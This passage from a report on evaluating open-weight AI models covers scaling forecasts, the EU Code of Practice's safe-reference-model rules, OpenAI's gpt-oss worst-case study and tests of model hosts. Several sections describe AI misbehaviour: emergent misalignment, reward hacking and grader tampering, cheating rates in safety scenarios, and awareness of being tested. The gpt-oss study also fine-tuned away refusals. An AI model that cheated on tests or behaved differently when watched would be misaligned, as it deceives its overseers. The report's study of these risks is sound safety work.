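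The same mistake can make a published family of models seem to improve faster with compute than it does. Suppose a small model scores 50 when a well-trained one would have scored 55, and a model with ten times the compute scores 65. A straight line through the actual scores predicts 95 after another hundredfold increase in compute. If the small model had scored 55, the line would predict 85. Nezhurina and colleagues suggest that EuroLLM, a European model family, may be an example. Its 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.52 on their tests, while their own FineWeb-Edu model averaged 0.57 with about a thirteenth of the compute. EuroLLM is multilingual and the tests are mostly in English, so poor training may not fully explain its lower score.

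### Smooth loss and sudden success

Even an accurate forecast of loss may say little about what a model will be able to do. If a task requires a 20-token answer with every token right, success can stay near zero while the loss falls steadily:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% |
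| 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 82% |

A researcher who tested the first two models on 100 such tasks would probably see one success or none from each, and could easily conclude that the ability wasn't improving. Multiple-choice tests have a similar threshold, because the score doesn't change until the right option becomes the most likely one.

One solution is to record the probability of the right answer as well as whether the model chose it. Magnusson and colleagues found that this often made small models more informative. On two programming tests that were too hard for their small models, ranking datasets by the number of correct answers was little better than guessing, while ranking them by the probability of the correct answer was right about 80% of the time. Using probabilities didn't help on two mathematics tests, and it became less useful as the small models approached the size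 of the target model, where accuracy usually predicted better.

Many forecasts first predict loss from compute, then predict test score from loss. The curve relating loss to test score is usually S-shaped. If every small model is still on the flat part at the bottom, researchers can't tell where the scores start to rise. Similarly, they can't tell how hard a question is if every small model fails it.

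In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often test scores improve smoothly enough to forecast. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) closely followed a simple curve as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

The 39% describes one set of models and tasks, not the chance that a forecast for a new task will succeed. Some of the irregular tasks might look regular with larger models or a different scoring method. On CommonsenseQA, for example, scores changed direction in the earlier study but improved smoothly in the *DataDecide* models, which chose from a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the *DataDecide* models showed no trend, probably because their losses were too similar, but the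 earlier study found a clearer one.

The text used to measure the loss matters too. When Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two training datasets on CoQA, a test of conversational questions, one seemed better if they measured loss on web pages and the other if they measured it on computer code. Models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities. For this reason, Lourie and colleagues (2026) recommend their small-scale method for comparing model designs on fixed data, and say it is limited in predicting the effects of changing the data. Wang and colleagues are more optimistic, but they tried to rank datasets, which is easier than forecasting scores.

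A forecast for a particular task is more credible if the researcher has tested it on a larger model left out of the fit. Performance could still jump suddenly in models larger than any tested.

### What a small model can show about safety

Safety researchers use small models to study behaviour that would be expensive or dangerous to produce in large ones. They draw conclusions of different strengths, which need different evidence:

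| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The behaviour can occur | One model that shows it after some treatment, and the same model without the treatment for comparison |
| The treatment has the same direction of effect in larger models | The same treatment and test at several sizes, preferably in more than one model family, with the largest close to the target |
| The behaviour is as common in larger models | Measurements on the larger model itself, or a forecast that has already worked on larger models, with the same prompts, tools and scoring |

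Experiments on small models can show that a behaviour occurs. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on bad advice about one subject starts giving harmful answers about unrelated ones. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced this in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. The effect doesn't require a large model, so researchers with one graphics card can look for its cause and test remedies.

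In one such experiment, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models, one each for medicine, finance and sports, on 168 prompts about other subjects, with eight answers per prompt. The medicine model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

The paper also used the original model as a reference. It took pairs of fixed answers, one misaligned and one acceptable, and measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the log-likelihood towards the misaligned one. All three models had shifted towards the misaligned answer on nine of the ten held-out pairs. The medical model had written the answers, so the shift in the other two suggests that different kinds of bad advice have a partly shared effect.

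These percentages are not forecasts for a commercial model. Researchers deliberately trained the tested models to misbehave, and changing only the subject of the fine-tuning data shifted the percentages by almost 8 points. A very small model also writes more incoherent text, so its misalignment rate depends on whether researchers count that text as misaligned, count it as acceptable or exclude it.

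Finding no effect in a small model is weaker evidence than finding one. A model that can't recognise a loophole can't exploit it, and the same training might have a different result in a model that recognises the loophole.

One comparison suggests that tests on a small model can underestimate a problem in a larger one. The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes fine-tuning OpenAI models to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Successful cheating on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Cheating generalised more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, both in the final rate and in the relative increase. Both are closed models, and the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

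### Does awareness of being tested grow with size?

If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, it may behave better during the test. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for this ability in models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

Researchers used probes, which compute a score from a model's activations. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for prompts that resembled ordinary use from the average for prompts that resembled a test. They used this difference to score 400 other prompts and measured how well the scores separated the two kinds, using AUC. The best layer's AUC moved further from 0.5 as the models got larger. The researchers describe this trend as a power law, the same general type of curve as the one for loss.

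The evidence for a law is thin. The paper counts 15 models from four families but names only ten in those families. The main analysis leaves out Qwen models because of "anomalous awareness patterns", and in those models the signal did not grow with size. Excluding models that break a trend makes the trend look stronger. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in its family, didn't follow the general pattern either.

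The method may also account for some of the increase. Larger models usually have more layers, so there are more chances for one to score well by luck. The score was the distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that got most prompts backwards would count as a success. Changing only the template that formats the prompt for GPT-OSS 20B made the signal much weaker.

Later work supports the existence of the signal more than it supports the law. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, including two from the newer Qwen3 family. The best layer had an AUC above 0.7 in all six. The title of *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) suggests that the signal moves to a different depth as models grow. If so, comparing probes at the same relative depth in a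 small and a large model may not be fair.

All these probes detect information inside a model, but the model may not use that information. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that their curve could help forecast deceptive behaviour, but they didn't measure any behaviour. To measure it, a researcher would have to give models of several sizes the same task, once presented as a test and once as real work, and compare what they do.

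### Does cheating follow capability or training?

Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. An AI agent might skip a required check, work out the answer from a file it wasn't meant to use, or alter the program that grades it. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes such loopholes in its tasks. If cheating depended mainly on capability, evaluators might be able to forecast it from smaller models, but size alone will be a poor guide if cheating depends mainly on how developers train their models.

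Late-2026 results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, offer a rough check. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. The table combines its figures with others reported by iAfrica, a news site:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
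| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The smallest differences in score mean little. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could explain the whole gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%.

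The model with the lowest cheating rate is from OpenAI's most capable line, and the one with the highest is from Google's line of smaller, cheaper models, so the results don't fit the idea that more capable models simply cheat more. Whether the weights are open doesn't seem to matter much either. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were worse.

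Training is a more likely explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven lowest places. But these companies also make some of the most capable models, so the results would look much the same if greater capability made models cheat less. Google's three models differ by more than 50 points, but they vary in both capability and training, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right either.

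Whatever the cause, an evaluator couldn't have predicted these rates from the size of the models, or safely used one company's small model to estimate the rate for another company's large one. To separate the two explanations, a developer could train several sizes of one model the same way, test them all on the same scenarios, and repeat the test after adding training against cheating. The developer would have to record failed attempts to cheat separately from honest work, since a small model may have a low rate only because it isn't good enough at cheating.

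## When can an open model serve as the baseline for acceptable risk?

An open model can serve as the baseline when there is good reason to accept its risk and the new model is no better at anything dangerous. If the new model is better at something dangerous, the comparison can't show that the new model's risk is acceptable. A small open model is therefore rarely a useful baseline for a large one, and most of the reference models in this section are large.

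### Two arguments from marginal risk

Developers and regulators use marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what is already available, in two different arguments.

The availability argument is that a new model adds little risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere. An attacker who can download a model that writes working exploits gains little from another that is no better. This holds even if the existing model is unsafe, but only if the attacker can obtain and run it.

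The acceptance argument is that if a developer or regulator has examined one model and found its risk acceptable, another model that is no more dangerous should be acceptable too. The reference model can be closed, but the argument works only if the earlier judgement was right.

| | People can already use the reference, but nobody has assessed its risk | Someone has assessed the reference's risk and accepted it |
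|---|---|---|
| The target is no more capable | The target adds little, but the total risk may already be too high | The target's risk is probably acceptable |
| The target is more capable | The target may add risk, and the total is unknown | The earlier judgement doesn't cover the target |

Suppose a small open model solves 10% of a set of problems about growing viruses, and experts accept its risk because it is too weak to help anyone. A larger model that solves 9% is probably too weak as well. If the larger model solves 60%, the experts' reason no longer applies. It might still give a beginner too little help to be dangerous, but the evaluator has to determine that by studying the larger model itself, not from the small model's score.

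Both arguments also depend on the tests measuring what makes a model dangerous. If two models each score 98% on a chemistry quiz, one may still be far better at planning an experiment.

### The EU's conditions for a safe reference model

The European Union uses the acceptance argument in its rules for the most advanced models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies can meet the safety and security obligations of the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

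Under Appendix 2.1, a company may treat a model as a "safe reference model" for one of these risks if three conditions hold:

1. The model was on the market before the safety chapter came out on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with the finding that its risks are acceptable, and the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, has received the report.
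2. The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the company's own models. It also presumes it for other models if the company has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

Because of the date in the first condition, some reference models never had to go through the Code's assessment. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were all on the EU market when the chapter came out. Under the second condition, open models are easier to use as references than another company's closed models, but downloading the weights isn't always enough. A company might also need to know how the developer trained the model and what its safeguards do.

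The Code is unclear about whether a small open model can be a reference. Its glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, which would exclude most small ones. But it also lists safe reference models among "similar models", which may be "with or without systemic risk". This seldom matters in practice, because a model powerful enough to fall under the Code will usually outscore a small one.

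### Showing that a new model is similarly safe

Appendix 2.2 has three more conditions, which the new model must meet to count as "similarly safe or safer" than the reference:

1. The company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. On relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks, all the new model's scores are at or below the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
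3. There are no known differences between the models, for example in design, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. There are also no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

Where the company is uncertain about the reference or the measurements, it must leave a sufficiently wide safety margin.

The second condition requires more data than it may seem to. Suppose two models each get half the questions right on a test of 150. If their errors are unrelated, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 11 points, so the new model could be substantially stronger despite the equal scores. If the models really are equal, the company would need about 3,400 questions for an 80% chance of ruling out a lead of 3 points or more, at the usual 5% risk of error. It would need fewer if the models tended to get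 the same questions right. Few tests of dangerous abilities have nearly that many questions.

### What a company gains

A model that qualifies escapes several duties:

| Duty | When the company can skip it |
|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluation of the model (Appendix 3.5) | When the model qualifies for the risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators once the model is on the market (Measure 3.5) | When the model qualifies for the risk in question |
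| An updated report to the AI Office every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable (Measure 7.6) | When the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified |
| A public summary of the model's report (Measure 10.2) | When the model qualifies |
| A public summary of the company's safety framework (Measure 10.2) | When all the company's models qualify |

The company must still test the model itself, decide whether its risks are acceptable, and send a report to the AI Office. In the report, it must justify its choice of reference and its claim that the new model is similarly safe. But most of the duties that no longer apply involve outside scrutiny, which could have revealed a mistake in the comparison. With less of that scrutiny, the AI Office would have to find the mistake from the company's own report.

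A model can lose its status as a reference, for example if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. Companies that relied on it then have six months to find another suitable reference or carry out every duty they had skipped. Other rules still apply in the meantime. If the reason for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, the company must update its report within a reasonable time. If the risks are no longer acceptable, it must also act on them, which can mean restricting or withdrawing the model.

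### The exemption from security duties

The Code also uses the availability argument in a separate rule on security. Commitment 6 requires companies to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, but it exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing an exempt model, since they could download a more capable one.

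This rule doesn't require anyone to have found the open model safe. It also has no six-month period, which would add little because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The rule is less clear about what "inferior" means. A closed model might be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at designing proteins, and the rule doesn't specify which capabilities count. The glossary does specify that the comparison is with a single version of a model, so a company can't claim the exemption by showing that its model is weaker than one open model in biology and a different one in hacking.

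### Can small increases add up?

Suppose a reference model solves 40% of a biology test. The company's next model solves 42%, which the company treats as a minor increase. If each new model becomes the reference for the next and each gains another 2 points, the tenth will solve 60%, even though every comparison showed only a minor increase.

The rules for reference models neither clearly permit nor clearly forbid using a model that itself qualified by comparison. A model can become a reference after completing "the full systemic risk assessment", and one that qualified by comparison has skipped outside evaluation. The six-month rule refers to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests that such a model hasn't completed all of it. On that reading, it can't become a reference, and every comparison must be with a model that completed the full assessment. But a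 company could argue that its model completed everything the Code required of it, and the text doesn't expressly require the new model to be compared with the first reference in the chain.

Even if the Code allows chains, the company must also define levels of risk in advance, usually in terms of capability, and decide whether each model's risk is acceptable under them. A chain should therefore stop when a model reaches a level that the company can't accept. This safeguard works only if the company sets sensible levels and measures the model well, which is harder to check without outside evaluators. A simple remedy would be to compare every new model with the original reference as well as the latest one.

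Under Commitment 6, a closed model qualifies for the exemption only if it is inferior to an open one. But open models can improve step by step, and each new one may exempt more closed models. The open models' developers need not have signed the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* did not list Meta or the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot among the signatories.

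The same page showed no amendment to the chapter. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and continuing guidance from the AI Office. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to keep companies' use of the Code consistent. The taskforce would be a sensible place to decide whether one similarly safe model can serve as the reference for the next.

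### OpenAI's study before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI used both arguments when it decided to release its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Because anyone can retrain an open model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimates how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. The paper assumes the attacker has good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build such a model from scratch.

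They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and to answer questions from specialist datasets. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security challenges in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden string of text.

Wallace and colleagues compared the biology model with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The results depended on the test:

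| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Significantly ahead |

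Without fine-tuning or web search, gpt-oss was no better than some existing open model, or only slightly better, on most of these tests. The paper concludes that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology but wouldn't substantially advance it.

The case for accepting gpt-oss's risk relied on a comparison with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher on the test of practical knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two were about level on average. By then OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in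 biology, so being weaker than the company's best system would not have been enough to show that gpt-oss's risk was acceptable.

The study compared gpt-oss only with o3 on hacking, so it doesn't show how much gpt-oss added to what other open models could do. All versions of gpt-oss scored below o3. On a set of longer exercises in simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. These zeros can't rank the models, but they suggest that all of them lacked skills needed for a serious attack.

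Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. Suppose an existing model scores 40% as released and would score 55% after fine-tuning, while the new model scores 50% after fine-tuning. The new model would appear to be 10 points above the existing one when it is 5 points below. This error makes the release look riskier than it is, which is safer than the opposite error.

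Other errors could make gpt-oss look safer than it is. The training sets were fairly small and the tools were simple. An attacker might also teach the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods but not the merits of releasing the weights.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI ran the tests and wanted to release the model, so METR's check of the methods is useful but doesn't replace an independent repeat of the experiments.

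### A government comparison

Governments also use open models as references, though usually to track progress instead of to approve a release. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a Chinese open model about three weeks after its release. CAISI compared it with earlier open models and with closed American ones. This table gives some of the scores, in per cent:

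| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 |
| Fixing faults in software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 |

On all seven tests of software, science and mathematics, GLM-5.2 was within about 2 points of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It led by about 7 points on the hacking challenges, although CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's score from part of the test. By the availability argument, GLM-5.2 added little in mathematics but may have added something in hacking. Readers could have missed this difference if they saw only an overall score, because hacking would have been a small part of it.

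CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same on its narrow hacking tasks. But *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), a study by the security company Irregular, found that GLM-5.2 solved none of a set of long attack scenarios, while Opus 4.6 did better.

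The light-weight benchmarks in the EU's rules can miss differences in risk between models. If GLM-5.2 were the accepted reference and Opus 4.6 the new model, the two might score the same on short tasks. The company could then skip outside evaluation for cyberattacks, even though the new model was better at carrying out a whole attack.

### When refusals hide ability

A model that refuses a task usually gets no marks for it, so its score depends on both its ability and how often it refuses. In the gpt-oss study, the released model scored zero on the questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals and trained it further, it beat the human experts' baseline on the same questions.

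Refusals can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a closed model refuses 30% of hacking tasks and solves 60% of the rest, for a score of 42%. An open model refuses nothing and solves 50%. The open model scores 8 points higher overall, but the closed model's success rate on the tasks it attempts is 10 points higher than the open model's.

The relevant figure depends on the threat. Refusals protect against someone who uses the closed model through the company's servers, as long as he can't get around them. They are a much smaller obstacle to someone who steals the closed model's weights or downloads an open model, because he can retrain the model not to refuse. Comparisons used to decide whether to release or protect weights should therefore use versions that don't refuse.

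SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 and judged it only a few months behind the closed models in ability. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. These refusals are good evidence that an ordinary user would find GLM-5.2 more helpful for an attack, though the unfinished test is weak evidence of how well Opus 4.7 can hack.

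CAISI partly kept refusals from lowering scores in its ability tests by having the closed models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers that block answers, switched off. Both open and closed models still had the refusals that developers had trained into them. In separate tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. A single refusal rate would therefore be a poor guide to how much refusals had lowered a particular score.

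### What if the baseline keeps rising?

The main objection to the availability argument is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If one model adds a lot of risk, an equally dangerous model released after it will appear to add almost none.

Z.ai's next model shows how fast this can happen. The company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2 came out. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of further testing. It then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). After that release, another developer planning an open model of the same strength could point to GLM-5.3 instead of having to explain why the increase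 in risk was acceptable.

Supporters of the argument can reply that it is still correct about each decision taken separately. If attackers already have GLM-5.3, withholding an equally capable model won't take GLM-5.3 away from them, and it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. This is a fair reason not to blame the second developer for the whole risk. But it doesn't show that the total risk is tolerable, and if every developer reasons this way, nobody is responsible for that total.

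Wallace and colleagues recommend also considering absolute risk, because a series of open releases could raise risk to a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little. A developer can set a limit in advance, such as meaningful help to a novice making a biological weapon, and keep it fixed whatever other companies release. The developer can also compare each new model with the open models available on a fixed date, to show the total increase in risk since then.

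### Available to whom?

Another objection is that a model may be on the market because nobody examined it, or because its developer accepted a risk that others would not. If the model is only a few months old, the absence of a disaster is weak evidence of safety, since a serious attack can take longer to prepare. The availability argument holds even if the reference model is unsafe, but a developer who relies on it can claim only that her model adds little risk.

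Even that claim may be wrong if few people can run the reference. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill fourteen graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. A 20-billion-parameter model with the same abilities would fit on one. Releasing it openly could add risk even though it scored no higher, because far more people could use those abilities on their own machines, where no company can monitor them. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of running and fine-tuning among the factors their scores leave out.

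The same caution applies to using a closed model as the reference. OpenAI can monitor how people use o3, block accounts and withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once people have downloaded gpt-oss, so the two models may not pose equal risk even if they are equally capable. OpenAI partly allowed for this by testing gpt-oss without its refusals and by giving more weight than in earlier releases to how the model would change risk relative to existing models.

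### How well do developers test open models?

The acceptance argument requires a properly assessed reference, and few open models qualify. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, proposes four criteria for evaluating open models in proportion to their particular risks. It also reviews 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

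A poorly tested reference affects the two arguments differently. In the availability argument, it usually leads evaluators to underestimate what people can already do, and so to overestimate what a new model adds. In the acceptance argument, it can lead them to accept a dangerous model. If nobody has noticed that the reference can help with a biological attack, a new model with the same ability will pass the comparison.

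Evaluators can reduce this problem because the weights are public. They can download the reference, remove its refusals, fine-tune it and run it on the same tests as the new model, without asking the developer for permission. This takes more work than copying scores from a published report, and even with OpenAI's resources, Wallace and colleagues said they lacked the capacity to do it for every model they compared. A smaller organisation could start with the strongest open reference, since it is the most likely to change the result.

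## What can go wrong with the reference model itself?

A reference model's behavior depends on how it is run. The same weights can score 16 points lower on a test because of the software that runs them, and a change of prompt can lower the score even more. An evaluator who overlooks this may credit the target with a lead that comes from how she ran the reference. The weights may also be damaged or malicious, and developers may have tuned their models to beat this particular reference. Any fixed reference also falls further behind as new models come out.

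### One name, several models

Many evaluators rent open models from hosting companies, which often save money by changing how a model runs. A common change is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The model then needs less memory, but its calculations are less exact.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, compares hosted models with its own copies of the official weights. On a test of calling outside programs in the right format, its copy of gpt-oss-120b scored 37%, while some hosts' versions scored 22%. A target that scored 40% would lead by 3 points or by 18, depending on which copy of the reference model the evaluator used. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 capped output length so tightly that the model ran out of room before it finished reasoning, and the strictest caps cut its score on hard science questions by half or more. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4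 Pro matched the official weights, so the problem varies by model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that in a test by Epoch AI across 15 hosts, GLM-4.6, an older model, scored from around 80% to below 40% on graduate-level science questions.

The text that reaches the model can differ too. Software adds a chat template, a layout and set of markers, around a user's message before the model reads it. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises people to use copies of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, with templates from after a particular update. Two evaluators who downloaded "Kimi K2", one before the update and one after, could therefore give the model different inputs for the same question. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that the developer now publishes a set of tests, along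 with its own service's scores, so that users can check other hosts.

### The same weights on different software

Running the model oneself removes the host but not the software. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models on five inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its text, and on a standard library as the reference. They kept the weights, prompts, numerical precision and graphics card the same, and always took the most likely token. The table gives some of the scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, in per cent:

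| Model | Standard library | LMDeploy | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 | 84.5 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5 | 73.5 | 61.9 |

The models rank in the same order in every column, and they did so in 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and test. But the gaps between them varied widely. Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by about 12 points on the standard library and by about 29 on Ollama, so running both models on the same engine doesn't guarantee that the engine's effects cancel out. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts designed to get around its safety training also varied by 8.9 points between engines.

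Pape and colleagues trace some of the differences to default settings in some engines, which the user can correct, and the rest to rounding. Engines do the same sums in different ways, so they get slightly different token probabilities. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that even within one engine, swapping only the code for attention, one of the model's main calculations, changed the generated text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

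A changed text often still leads to the same answer, so scores on tests with many questions move less than these percentages suggest. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much small models' scores vary with numerical settings. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, the standard deviation reached 8.4 points for one model. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was at most 1.6 points.

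### Testing which model a host is running

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical test for whether a host is running the model it advertises. The evaluator collects completions of the same prompts from the host and from a trusted copy of the weights. For any two completions of one prompt, she counts the positions at which they have the same token, and then computes

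$$\text{distance} = \bar{k}_{\text{copy, copy}} + \bar{k}_{\text{host, host}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{copy, host}}$$

where each $\bar{k}$ is the average count for pairs of that kind. Suppose two completions from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the host match at 14, and one from each match at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 20, or 6. If both were the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance alone produces, she draws both samples from the trusted copy many times and repeats the calculation.

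With 25 prompts and an average of ten completions for each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for altered models and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text. The test was much less likely to detect a model when the only change was from 32 to 16 bits per weight.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024. They flagged the 11 that differed from Meta's weights at both full and half precision. One company's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the official weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's versions passed. The researchers disclose that Liang, one of them, co-founded that company, and say that they shared no results with any of the nine before publication.

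A flagged model isn't necessarily worse. On a programming test, the distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

Later tests try to catch hosts that substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* compares each of the host's answers with answers from a local copy. If the models are the same, the host's answer should be equally likely to take any rank among the local ones. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest hosts choose their own temperature, repetition penalties and hidden instructions, which complicates both this test and the 2024 one. The company adapted both tests and set thresholds that would accept all these variations. With 200 requests, the adapted tests never detected a host that replaced 10% of answers.

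The company's own method has four steps:

1. The evaluator runs the claimed model locally and computes how surprising it finds each of the host's answers, compared with a typical answer of its own.
2. She adjusts the temperature once for the whole batch, which absorbs most differences between honest hosts.
3. She counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
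4. She compares that count with the counts from many honest configurations.

This method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest hosted versions at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model supplied 10% of the answers, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model at the same size, and in one of these the method never detected it. The tests were run by a company on its own product, so an independent comparison would be useful.

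An evaluator is most likely to miss substitutes this similar. Light compression can also be hard to spot. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that whether an auditor can tell a 4-bit copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the 16-bit original depends on the test prompts. These audits also need a trusted copy of the model, and an evaluator who can run that copy may do better to use it as the reference instead of the hosted model.

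### Broken files and tampered weights

Even an official download may not work. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally. Seven of them each solved at most six of 164 programming tasks, although less compressed versions of the same models worked. All seven were heavily compressed models of 4 billion parameters or fewer, which someone might choose as a reference that needs little computing power. They still produced text at normal speed, without crashing or refusing to answer.

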